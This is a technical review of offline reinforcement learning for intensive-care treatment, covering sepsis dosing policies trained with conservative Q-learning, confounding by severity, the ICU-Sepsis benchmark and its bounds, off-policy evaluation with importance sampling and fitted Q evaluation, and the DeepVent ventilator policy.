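The AI Clinician has had only limited testing beyond old records. In a first study, XP1, its developers ran it in "shadow mode" and showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. The registry entry for the follow-up, XP2, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces, describes a real-time test at the bedside in four intensive care units in London, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would record whether the recommended dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. The study was due to run from February to June 2023. In November 2023, Nagendran and colleagues still described the prospective evaluation as ongoing, and the registry entry, last updated on the day the study was due to start, lists its status as unknown. XP2 is a feasibility study without a comparison group, so it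 can measure how often doctors reject the advice but not whether patients do better with it.

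## Sepsis: policies trained with conservative Q-learning

The AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 groups and dropped transitions with too few cases. Later researchers fed each patient's measurements directly into a neural network, which keeps more detail but leaves no repeated cases to count. Several teams have therefore used conservative Q-learning (CQL) to lower the estimated values of rare doses.

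### Doses closer to the doctors'

*A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) tries to fix a deep Q-network that Raghu and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III in 2017. That network performed poorly for the sickest patients, who are rare in the records. Kaushik and colleagues argue that it overestimated the value of treatments that such patients had rarely or never received. They kept its architecture and reward and added the CQL penalty, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Each state holds 48 variables for a four-hour period, and the 25 actions form a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels similar to the AI Clinician's. The final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death. Intermediate rewards depend on lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure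 from 0 to 24.

Doctors seldom gave vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores of 15 or below, but often gave high doses to patients with scores above 15. The CQL network reproduced those high doses in the sickest group, but the ordinary network did not. This comparison is based on histograms, with no measurement of how much closer the CQL doses were to the doctors' doses.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports numbers for a similar comparison. CQL had an F1 score, which measures agreement with the clinicians from 0 to 1, of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) and 0.06 for an ordinary deep Q-network. CQL's typical error in fluid volume was 15% smaller than the ordinary network's. Its error in vasopressor dose was 0.30, compared with the network's 0.44, but a policy of never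 giving any drug had an error of 0.32, because most patients receive no vasopressor.

CQL penalizes the policy for departing from the doctors' decisions, so a closer match to the doctors shows that the penalty works as designed, but it doesn't show that patients would do better. Behaviour cloning might have matched the doctors even more closely, but Kaushik and colleagues did not include it. Their histograms also pool all the patients in a severity group. If a doctor gives one patient a high dose and another in the same group none, and the policy does the reverse, the two histograms are identical.

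Their other evidence is that mortality was lowest where the given dose matched the recommended one, but Gottesman and colleagues obtained the same dose-gap curve from random doses. Kaushik and colleagues did no off-policy evaluation and say that their model needs one. Fang and colleagues reported such an evaluation, but it was also inconclusive. Weighted importance sampling gave values of −4.10 for CQL, −5.83 for IQL and −3.84 for random doses, with a spread of 1.43 for CQL.

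### Why treatment looks harmful

The dose-gap curve is misleading because doctors treat sicker patients more heavily, and sicker patients die more often whatever they receive. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity, and it can distort a learned policy in the same way. This isn't a problem if the learner can compare equally sick patients, but the records often omit signs of severity that the doctor saw.

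In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients whose records look alike, 200 are in shock. A vasopressor lowers the risk of death both for these patients and for the other 800.

| | Milder illness | Shock | All, as the learner sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressor | 80 patients, 4 deaths (5%) | 160 patients, 64 deaths (40%) | 240 patients, 68 deaths (28%) |
| No vasopressor | 720 patients, 72 deaths (10%) | 40 patients, 20 deaths (50%) | 760 patients, 92 deaths (12%) |

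The learner has only the last column, so it selects a policy of withholding the drug from everyone and predicts that 12% will die. Under that policy, 18% would actually die, more than the 16% who died under the doctors. Giving everyone the drug would have lowered mortality to 12%.

Pessimism about rare actions does not correct this error. Neither option is rare, and ten times as many patients would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. CQL even makes the error larger. On a scale where survival counts as 1, the drug starts with a value of 0.717 and no drug with 0.879. Doctors chose the drug 24% of the time. If the penalty samples both options equally, it changes the values as follows:

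$$Q(\text{drug}) = 0.717 - \alpha\left(\frac{0.5}{0.24}-1\right), \qquad Q(\text{no drug}) = 0.879 - \alpha\left(\frac{0.5}{0.76}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the values become 0.608 and 0.913, so the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.30. A larger $\alpha$ widens it further.

Where doctors treat most patients in a given state, the penalty favors treatment instead. This may have happened in the sickest group studied by Kaushik and colleagues, where high vasopressor doses were common. The policy then recommends treatment because doctors usually gave it, and the penalty does not improve the estimate of the drug's effect.

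### An attempt to separate the sick from the very sick

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, looked for this bias in a learned policy. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with 200 groups of similar patients and 30 dose combinations. They trained the policy with ordinary tabular Q-learning, using a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The method did not penalize rare doses, but it could not recommend a dose that nobody in the group had received.

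The program shows the doctor a range of doses instead of a single one. Liu and colleagues retrained it on 100 random resamples of the patients and rejected a dose if its value was below the best dose's with 99% confidence. By this test, 69.9% of the doctors' decisions were inferior. But resampling measures only the noise from having a limited number of patients. Every resample contains the same confounding, so a biased estimate can pass the test easily, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

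The learned policy was closer to a policy of minimal treatment than to the doctors' decisions. In septic shock, it recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them, but the highest fluid volumes more often. Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to groups that mix patients of different severity, as in the example above.

To fix this, they changed how the program forms the groups. Standard clustering gives all measurements equal importance. They first used a statistical method called canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of measurements most closely related to the treatment given, whether the patient survived and whether the patient met the definition of sepsis or septic shock. They then clustered patients on the five strongest combinations. The measurements included doses from the previous 12 hours, because a normal blood pressure means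 something different in a patient who is already on a vasopressor.

Patients in shock were then more often grouped separately from other patients. Where a group still mixed them, doctors had given both more similar doses, which suggests that the new groups captured more of what the doctors were responding to. But Liu and colleagues compared only the groups, not the resulting policies, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The policy that resembled minimal treatment already used the new groups. Regrouping also cannot separate patients by facts that the hospital never recorded.

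With added rewards for each fall in the predicted risk of death, the policy rejected fewer of the doctors' decisions (64.0%), but it recommended 13.6% less fluid and recommended vasopressors less often in sepsis and shock.

### Common doses that lead to uncommon patients

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that CQL has another gap. Its penalty applies to actions in the states that the records contain, but does not limit which states a new policy reaches. A litre of fluid over four hours may be an ordinary choice at each step, yet few patients in the records will have received ten in a row. By then the network is estimating values for a kind of patient it has no data on.

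Yan and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar states is sound, but their broader claim that CQL can only encourage imitation of clinicians and cannot improve on them is too strong. In the simulated robot tasks of Kumar and colleagues, CQL clearly outperformed the behaviour in its records when those records mixed good and bad runs.

Yan and colleagues use a classifier, which they call the guardian, to put a boundary around combinations of state and dose. They first estimate the density of the recorded cases, which is high where many cases lie close together and low where there are few. They then search for the density below which a chosen small share of those cases falls. The guardian classifies any combination with a lower density as outside the boundary.

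The next component is a model of the patient. Given a state and a dose, it looks up the most similar cases in the records and predicts what happens next from what happened to them. A policy can then practise on simulated patients. Each step outside the guardian's boundary costs one point. Separate safety costs apply when oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

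$$\max_\pi V_{\text{reward}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{outside}}(\pi)\le c_0,\quad V_{\text{oxygen}}(\pi)\le c_1,\quad V_{\text{urine}}(\pi)\le c_2$$

Each $V$ is the expected total reward over the simulated stay, with later steps discounted. The reward at each step is one divided by the SOFA score, so it rises as organ function improves.

Limiting the average number of steps outside the boundary also limits how many patients ever cross it. If a policy takes an average of 0.05 such steps per patient, at most 5% of patients can ever leave the region that the records cover. Yan and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee for a polynomial boundary, although their experiments use the density estimate because it is easier to compute. The guarantee does not ensure that treatment inside the region is safe. The safety costs add some protection, but they limit only an average,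 so one patient can have low oxygen for a long time if enough others do not.

### The CQL baseline and the 78% claim

Yan and colleagues tested the policies on MIMIC-III sepsis patients. A policy "matches" the clinicians when its doses fall within a set distance of theirs.

| Policy | Matches clinicians | Raises treatment when oxygen or urine output is low | Estimated mortality | Mean total reward |
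|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| CQL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% | 93.3 |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% | 110.3 |
| Full method | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% | 111.0 |
| Full method without guardian | about 0% | 49.6% | not given | 7.7 |

CQL raised treatment in only 13% of the situations where Yan and colleagues consider this appropriate. The measure is doubtful, however, because low oxygen can be a sign of too much fluid, in which case more fluid would make it worse. The full method without its guardian scored best on this measure, yet its policy almost never matched the clinicians and changed vasopressor doses about twelve times as sharply as they did. That comparison does show that training inside a patient model produces a very poor policy without some limit on where the policy can go.

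The evidence that CQL drifts into unfamiliar states comes from two-dimensional maps, in which its simulated patients spread well beyond the recorded ones. Adding the guardian kept them close to the recorded patients. But in the CQL version, the guardian works only through actions, assigning a large negative value to any next dose that falls outside the boundary when combined with a recorded state. A stricter rule about actions was therefore enough to remove most of the visible drift, which weakens the argument that CQL drifts because it restricts only actions.

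The claimed 78% reduction is the fall in estimated mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%. Yan and colleagues estimated mortality by letting each policy treat simulated patients and counting how many reached a "dead" state before the simulation ended. They ran these simulations in the same nearest-neighbour model they had used to train their own policy, so that policy could have learned to exploit the model's errors. CQL was trained on the records, not in the simulator. This difference could explain part or even most of the full method's lead over CQL.

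The simulation is also short, with data covering 20 four-hour steps (a little over three days), so a patient who would have died on day five counts as a survivor. In the table, the guardian raised CQL's reward by 18% and its estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. If both measures tracked patients' health, a higher reward should have come with lower estimated mortality.

Confounding by severity is probably the most serious problem. The 13 variables that describe a patient include oxygen levels, bilirubin and urine output, but not blood pressure or lactate. Doctors decide on vasopressors largely by blood pressure. Patients with similar measurements who received no vasopressor will mostly have had adequate blood pressure, so the model will predict from their outcomes that a patient in shock would do just as well without the drug. The guardian accepts this prediction because there are many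 matching cases. The 78% figure is therefore very little help in estimating how many real patients would survive.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar guardian to decide how quickly to wean patients off a heart pump. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward where recorded cases are sparse, instead of setting a limit. It also penalises abrupt changes in pump level and rewards reducing support while the patient is stable. The resulting policy earned 28% more reward than other offline methods, but again on simulated patients. The paper's co-authors include an employee of Abiomed, which makes the pump.

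### Excessive doses, abrupt changes and no treatment

Algorithms without pessimism can give unsafe sepsis advice. Fang and colleagues examined a policy trained with DDPG, the standard method that had failed on offline data in Fujimoto and colleagues' robot simulations. The policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.44% of cases, compared with 2.27% for physicians. Its dose changed by more than 0.75 from one step to the next in 21.00% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians. They judged these outputs unsafe using thresholds from the medical literature, which links such high doses to higher mortality and sudden dose changes to dangerous swings in blood pressure.

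Fang and colleagues then trained a different kind of policy, a transformer that predicts treatment from the patient's history while keeping a cost within a limit. With a hand-written cost function, the policy never exceeded the thresholds because it never gave any vasopressor. They call this overly conservative. It would be dangerous for a patient in shock, but the policy scores perfectly if only excessive doses are counted.

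Their own solution learns the cost from data. One model generates treatment courses aimed at an unrealistically high reward, and a second learns to give these courses a high cost and the doctors' courses a low one. A treatment is then unsafe roughly to the extent that it differs from what the doctors did, so an unsafe habit that is common among doctors would get a low cost. The resulting policy never recommended more than 0.11 µg/kg/min. Fang and colleagues consider this appropriate, although it is close to the bottom of the range they give as typical, 0.1 to 0.2. This maximum is hard to reconcile with the vasopressor error of 1.13 they report for the policy, since a policy that never gave the drug had an error of only 0.32.

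In the same comparison, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a pessimistic method that forbids rare actions, may recommend too little treatment. On nearly every measure, its scores were close to those for giving no drugs. The vasopressor errors, for example, were 0.31 and 0.32, and the importance-sampling values were both −4.58. Such scores would be expected if BCQ had learned to recommend very little treatment, but Fang and colleagues do not list its doses or call them unsafe.

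Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, also report weak results for a baseline they call BCQ. It recommended the same treatment as clinicians in 3% of the cases where they chose fluids alone and 25% of the cases where they chose vasopressors alone. The study measured agreement with clinicians and applied no safety rule, so the mismatches are not proven errors. In the final system, two supervised models can overrule the learned policy when either is confident that a patient needs fluids or a vasopressor. The paper describes this rule as conservative, meaning that it favors treatment, whereas a pessimistic learner favors common actions.

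In long stays, a single reward at the end gives little information about hundreds of earlier decisions. Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined CQL with intermediate rewards based on Apache II, a score of how ill an intensive care patient is. They argue that many earlier models neglected safety and made "excessively extreme recommendations", and they use CQL to avoid extreme doses.

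*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) gives the clearest count of rule-breaking by a pessimistic policy. It combines IQL with a penalty for breaking four rules derived from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 international guidelines. In a simulator built from MIMIC-III, the policy still had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods compared. Adding a filter that checks each recommendation against the rules before it takes effect reduced the rate to 0.41%.

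The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. With so many changes, the filtered policy is effectively a different one, and an estimate of the original policy's survival rate no longer applies to it.

### Copying the withdrawal of care

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because the patient is dying and the family and medical team have chosen comfort care. The records show a very sick patient and a falling dose, but not the reason for the change. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) uses the term "toxic mimicry" for policies that copy this pattern in patients who should receive more treatment. Ren and Liao presented the work at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026.

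Ren and Liao compared two models trained on MIMIC-III. The first, a Decision Transformer, imitates the doctors' doses using the patient's past measurements, past doses and a target for future reward. The second does not receive past doses as input and is trained with a CQL penalty. Ren and Liao raised the lactate values of test patients in 15 steps and left everything else unchanged. High lactate is a warning sign, and they take the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines to require more treatment as it rises. The second model increased treatment steadily, by about 10%. The Decision Transformer reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then raised it partway back at the highest values.

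Another test lowered blood pressure, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. The Decision Transformer responded almost identically in both cases. On patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital, it recommended less vasopressor when all three signs worsened than when only blood pressure fell. Yet it had scored better than the other model on the standard measures. Its doses were closer to the doctors', and fitted Q evaluation gave it a value of 65.3, compared with 63.4.

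The unsafe output therefore came from an imitation method, and the researchers judged it by the model's average response to altered data. No clinician reviewed individual recommendations. The lactate test also combines fluids and vasopressors into one measure of intensity, so it cannot show which of the two the model reduced. The lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each model.

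CQL's part in the second model's success is unclear because Ren and Liao changed several things at once and did not test CQL by itself. They gave rare actions more weight when training the value estimates, which works against CQL's penalty on those actions. When the model was trained to imitate doctors, errors on active doses counted 21 times as much as errors where the doctor gave almost nothing. This weighting alone could explain much of the model's readiness to treat. CQL's penalty would favor withdrawing treatment wherever withdrawal is common in the records, but a reward for survival would discourage it, because the patients whose treatment stopped usually died.

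## The ICU-Sepsis benchmark: what patient records can say about an untried policy

Most of the survival estimates for sepsis policies came either from reweighting a few patients or from a simulator that a team had built for its own method. ICU-Sepsis is a public simulator, so different teams can test their policies on the same simulated patients. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, largely following the AI Clinician's procedure. It is a table of probabilities, so a computer can calculate exactly what share of simulated patients survive under any policy. But 87% of the table covers treatments that doctors rarely or never gave for patients in the same condition.

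### A simulated patient with gaps

Choudhary and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, and clustered the steps into 713 states. The reward is 1 if the patient survives for 90 days and 0 if the patient dies, with no discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate.

The table must list, for every state and dose, the probability of moving to each of the other states. The developers estimated these probabilities from counts only when doctors had given that dose more than 20 times in that state. Of the 17,825 state-dose pairs, 2,238 met this threshold, about three doses per state. The developers had to fill in the probabilities for the other 15,587 pairs.

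Choudhary and colleagues also tried a threshold of 5, as in the AI Clinician. The best policy in that version saved 96% of simulated patients, compared with 77% of real patients in the records, but the simulated patients stayed almost twice as long. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes. When they made random sets of doses unavailable, the policy's results varied more than those of the best policy under the higher threshold, which fits this explanation.

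In the simulator, with the threshold at 20, the best policy saves 88% of patients and the doctors' own policy saves 78%. That difference would still cut deaths by nearly half, but the developers did not check the result on other patients. They intend ICU-Sepsis for comparing learning algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

### Average or death

By default, choosing an unsupported dose has the same effect as picking one of the supported doses in that state at random. The software also offers a rule under which an unsupported dose leads straight to the patient's death. Choudhary and colleagues argue against this rule because an algorithm could improve its score a lot just by learning to avoid these invented deaths.

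Suppose a state has three supported doses, with survival rates of 80%, 76% and 72%, and a fourth dose that is unsupported. Policy A gives the fourth dose to half its patients and the best supported dose to the rest. Its survival rate under each rule is:

$$V_{\text{average}} = 0.5\times 0.80 + 0.5\times 0.76 = 0.78, \qquad V_{\text{death}} = 0.5\times 0.80 + 0.5\times 0 = 0.40$$

Policy B always gives the best supported dose and scores 0.80 under both rules.

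*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculated both values for a range of policies. The learned policies below are tabular, meaning they store their values in a table instead of a neural network.

| Policy | Simulated stays with an unsupported dose | Survival, death rule | Survival, average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 |
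| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 3.6% | 0.762 | 0.785 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 1.5% | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| BCQ, supported doses only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Best policy in the simulator | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under the average rule, random treatment does about as well as the doctors because about 86% of its choices are unsupported, and the simulator replaces each of these with a mix of doses that doctors often gave. The doctors' score falls to 0.416 under the death rule because they sometimes gave unusual doses too. Each of these doses is rare, but a typical state has about 22 of them. It is implausible that all those patients would have died, so the death rule serves only as a worst case.

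CQL loses little under the death rule because its penalty keeps it close to common doses. BCQ's own threshold is relative to the most common dose in the state, so it can allow a dose that doctors gave 20 times or fewer.

Under either rule, no unsupported dose can be better than the best supported one, so, as Alif and colleagues prove, restricting a policy to supported doses never lowers the best achievable score. This seriously limits the benchmark as a test of pessimism, because if a rare treatment were in fact best for some patients, ICU-Sepsis could not show what a pessimistic method loses by avoiding it.

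### Bounds on a policy's value

The two rules are still useful together. Take the supported part of the table as correct, and let $V_{\text{true}}$ be the survival rate if the unsupported doses had their real effects. Alif and colleagues prove that, under one assumption,

$$V_{\text{death}} \le V_{\text{true}} \le V_{\text{average}}$$

The lower bound requires no assumption, because the death rule counts every patient who receives an unsupported dose as dead, and the other patients' outcomes don't depend on how one fills in the table. The upper bound requires what the paper calls "no hidden benefit", which means that giving an unsupported dose once and then continuing with the policy is no better than giving a random supported dose. Nobody can check this from the records. It is plausible for doses that doctors avoid because they cause harm, but less so for doses that doctors avoid out of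 habit.

Without the assumption, every patient who receives an unsupported dose could survive, so the upper bound for policy A is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90.

Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another when the first policy's lower bound is above the second's upper bound. If there is no hidden benefit, policy B is certified to beat policy A, by 0.80 to 0.78. Without that assumption, policy A's upper bound rises to 0.90, so B can't be certified. B loses its certification once the fourth dose saves 80% of patients instead of 76%. That increase is one sixth of the largest possible hidden benefit, a fraction they call the breakdown value.

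The test covered 50 policies from 20 learning methods and was repeated over 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs of policies in which at least one could choose an unsupported dose, 46.3% passed with the assumption and 6.6% without it. Half of the claims that needed the assumption would fail if the hidden benefit were 9% of its maximum.

The policies' scores are so close together that few comparisons hold. In a separate set of 19 policies, all but the simulator's optimum scored between 0.777 and 0.803 under the average rule, including the doctors' policy and random treatment. Without the assumption, the gap between a policy's bounds equals the share of stays in which it gives an unsupported dose. A policy that gives one in 3% of stays therefore has an interval 0.03 wide, which is wider than the 0.026 range of those scores.

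CQL's survival rate is 0.785 and the doctors' is 0.782, a difference of three survivors per thousand patients. CQL's lower bound is 0.762, which is below the doctors' rate, so even with the assumption it cannot be shown to beat them. A randomised trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. Without the assumption, even the best policy in the simulator, at 0.875, cannot be shown to beat the doctors, because the doctors' upper bound is 0.892.

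Alif and colleagues recommend that benchmarks of this kind report an interval for each policy, how often the policy gives unsupported doses, and the breakdown value of each claim. A ranking by the average rule alone would put BCQ near the top without showing that its score could be ten percentage points lower.

### Errors in the supported part of the table

The theorem assumes that the probabilities for the 2,238 supported pairs are correct, but these are also estimates. To find out how much this matters, Alif and colleagues generated artificial hospital records from another sepsis simulator, whose true probabilities they could calculate, and used them to build benchmarks in the style of ICU-Sepsis. When they kept the true probabilities for supported doses, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong, including the 41,907 that depended on the no-hidden-benefit assumption. However,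 rare treatments in that simulator are mostly harmful, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. In artificial problems where they made rare actions beneficial, 68% of the comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong.

When the supported probabilities were estimated from records, as they must be in a real benchmark, 10.6% of certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of these errors came from comparing two policies that used only supported doses, so a better filling rule could not have prevented them.

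One benchmark used 2,000 hospital stays and accepted any dose with at least five cases. On this benchmark, five methods scored between 0.444 and 0.453 (on a scale from −1 to 1), slightly above IQL's 0.440. But their true values were between 0.364 and 0.422, below IQL's 0.431. All five chose only supported doses, and one, VI-LCB, also subtracts a penalty for low counts. However, VI-LCB counted cases in 10,000 stays simulated from the benchmark, and those counts cannot show whether a probability in the benchmark came from only five real patients.

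Wider intervals reduce such errors, but fewer pairs pass. Across seven test settings, resampling the hospital stays cut the share of wrong comparisons from 11.0% to 2.4% and the share of pairs that passed from 80% to 50%. Strict 95% confidence bounds covered at least 94% of the possible range of values, and no pairs passed.

Hidden differences between patients can be worse. When the simulated doctors could see whether a patient had diabetes but the benchmark's states left it out, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the states included it. The same kind of confounding makes vasopressors look harmful when the records omit signs of shock. Hiding blood glucose as well lowered the error rate to 9.8%, so the rate is hard to predict from how much information is missing. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients into clusters, and no one can run this check on it because the true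 effects are unknown.

### How few patients decide an estimate

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) needs no invented outcomes, because it only reweights what happened to real patients. Its weakness is how few of them count. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. With equal weights, it is simply the number of patients. For Anna and Ben, whose weights were 5 and 0.1, it is 1.04.

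The number of patients whose treatment fully matches a policy shrinks quickly as stays get longer. If doctors agree with a policy on 70% of decisions, independently at each step, 24% of four-step stays match it from start to finish, but only 1% of 13-step stays do. This left Gottesman and colleagues with only 25 usable test patients for their learned policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients, and those 167 stayed for an average of six steps.

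Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, show how this affects the choice of a policy. They trained BCQ on MIMIC-III data divided into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. Survival scored 100 and death 0, and the clinicians averaged 94.09. WIS scores were close to 100 for the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes and fell as the effective sample size grew. One policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19. About 94% of these patients survived, so two chosen at random have an 89% chance of both surviving, which would produce a perfect score.

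The scores also varied with the step length of the test data. Policies trained on four-hour steps scored 97.58 on one-hour test data, 91.35 on two-hour data, 94.92 on four-hour data and 92.66 on eight-hour data. Sun and Tang selected a policy separately for each test, using a minimum effective sample size that they set by hand. Two of these scores are above the clinicians' 94.09 and two are below, but all four 95% intervals include 94.09, so none of these results is good evidence that a policy is better or worse than the clinicians.

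Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a second value model, estimated a value of 95.43 for the policy on two-hour data, higher than the clinicians' value. Its intervals were usually a few tenths of a point wide, and several did not contain FQE's estimate. The intervals are much too narrow to cover errors in the value model.

### Choosing among policies

A developer often only needs to know which of several policies is best, and this is easier than estimating survival. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on an earlier version of the task with known probabilities. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths on 10,000 simulated stays, and scored them on another 10,000. They measured the correlation between each ranking and the true one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

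FQE reached 0.89 and WIS 0.74. A learned model of the patient reached 0.66, and a "doubly robust" method, which uses the importance weights to correct a value model, reached 0.64. The policies' own Q-values ranked them badly, with a correlation below 0.3, as one would expect if training had inflated those values. WIS could separate good policies from bad ones even though its estimates were very noisy, so Tang and Wiens suggest using WIS to make a shortlist and FQE to rank it. With a shortlist of 24, this worked at least as well as FQE alone and took less computation.

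These results probably make FQE look more reliable than it would be on real hospital records, which have much larger gaps in the treatments they cover. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the records covered every action well, and none of the 96 policies came from a pessimistic method. When the validation data came from near-optimal doctors who seldom tried other treatments, the selected policies were slightly worse. FQE is also the main source of performance scores for DeepVent, a policy for ventilator settings.

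### Shared records, shared errors

The simplest form of circular evaluation is to train and score a policy on the same patients, as with the two lucky patients in the dosing example. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they scored a sepsis policy in a patient model built from the policy's training data. It scored 70, although a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would score about 50.

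Testing on different patients solves this problem, but those patients usually come from the same hospital, with the same variables missing. In the vasopressor example, new patients from that hospital would make withholding the drug look just as safe. WIS, FQE and a simulator would repeat the error, because all three would compare treated and untreated patients using data that doesn't show who was in shock.

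This limits how much one can conclude when two methods agree. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a generative model of the patient, argues that neither simulation nor off-policy evaluation is enough alone, but that agreement between them is stronger evidence. Agreement does help rule out errors specific to one method, such as those caused by a few extreme weights, but it does not help rule out errors that both methods inherit from the records.

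Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) report such an agreement in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to propose doses as doctors do and used a separate value model to choose among its proposals. Doubly robust evaluation and FQE both scored the combination above the doctors on held-out MIMIC-III patients. But both methods relied on the same database, so an omission from its records could inflate both scores. Evaluation methods also sometimes disagree, as in Sun and Tang's two-hour test, where WIS scored the policy below the clinicians and FQE scored it above them.

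More realistic simulators fix other problems. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) criticise the fixed time steps of ICU-Sepsis and fit a model to MIMIC-III that predicts a patient's state after any interval. They also test policies on simulated versions of patients left out of the policies' training data. But each simulated patient is based on one real patient's record, which contains a single course of treatment. Any prediction of how that patient would have responded to a different course still depends on the model's assumptions.

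### What retrospective evaluation can do

Gottesman and colleagues defend the use of old records despite all this. They compare ignoring such data to telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience, never from colleagues. Trying an untested policy on patients without first checking the records would also be hard to justify.

Records are most useful for rejecting policies. A policy can be rejected if it does worse than an alternative even under the most favourable assumption about unsupported doses, which is that every one saves the patient. On ICU-Sepsis, the best policy beats 16 of the 18 others in the fixed set by this test, all except the doctors' policy and random treatment. This result still depends on the supported probabilities. Developers can also detect some failures without estimating survival, for example by counting how often a policy leaves very low blood pressure untreated.

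Pessimism also makes a policy easier to evaluate. Without any assumption about hidden benefit, CQL's interval on ICU-Sepsis is 3.6 percentage points wide, compared with 13.3 for BCQ and 98.9 for random treatment. For WIS, a policy closer to the doctors' own usually has a larger effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider only treatments that doctors have used, and to seek small changes to current practice. They also suggest recommending several options instead of one, which lets more patients count towards the estimate and leaves the final choice to the doctor.

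A policy that copied the clinicians exactly would be the easiest to evaluate, because it would have the largest possible effective sample size, but it would not improve care. A developer who discards every policy with a small effective sample size will tend to keep policies that imitate the clinicians, and a stronger CQL penalty also favors imitation. But a minimum effective sample size does not guarantee treatment similar to the clinicians'. Sun and Tang imposed one, and the policies they selected still distributed doses very differently from the clinicians.

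## Ventilators and sedation: safe ranges and missing goals

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Doctors keep adjusting it because the settings that deliver enough oxygen can also injure the lungs. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues present DeepVent, a policy for choosing these settings. They trained it with conservative Q-learning (CQL) because they expected an ordinary Q-network to overvalue settings that the records hardly cover. Their main evidence of safety is that DeepVent's choices fall within ranges that clinical studies support.

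### Three settings, 343 combinations

DeepVent chooses the tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2. Tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath, measured in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. Breaths that are too large overstretch the lungs. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left in the lungs after the patient breathes out. It keeps the air sacs from collapsing, but studies link high PEEP to inflammation and to air leaking into the space around the lungs. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, which is 21% for ordinary air. Too little oxygen deprives the organs, and too much is toxic.

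Kondrup and colleagues divided each setting into seven ranges, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 actions. DeepVent picks one every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation, using 36 patient variables. The records came from MIMIC-III, the Boston database used for most of the sepsis policies. The team built DeepVent by adding the CQL penalty, with $\alpha = 0.1$, to a double deep Q-network (DDQN). They also trained the DDQN without the penalty, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of pessimism.

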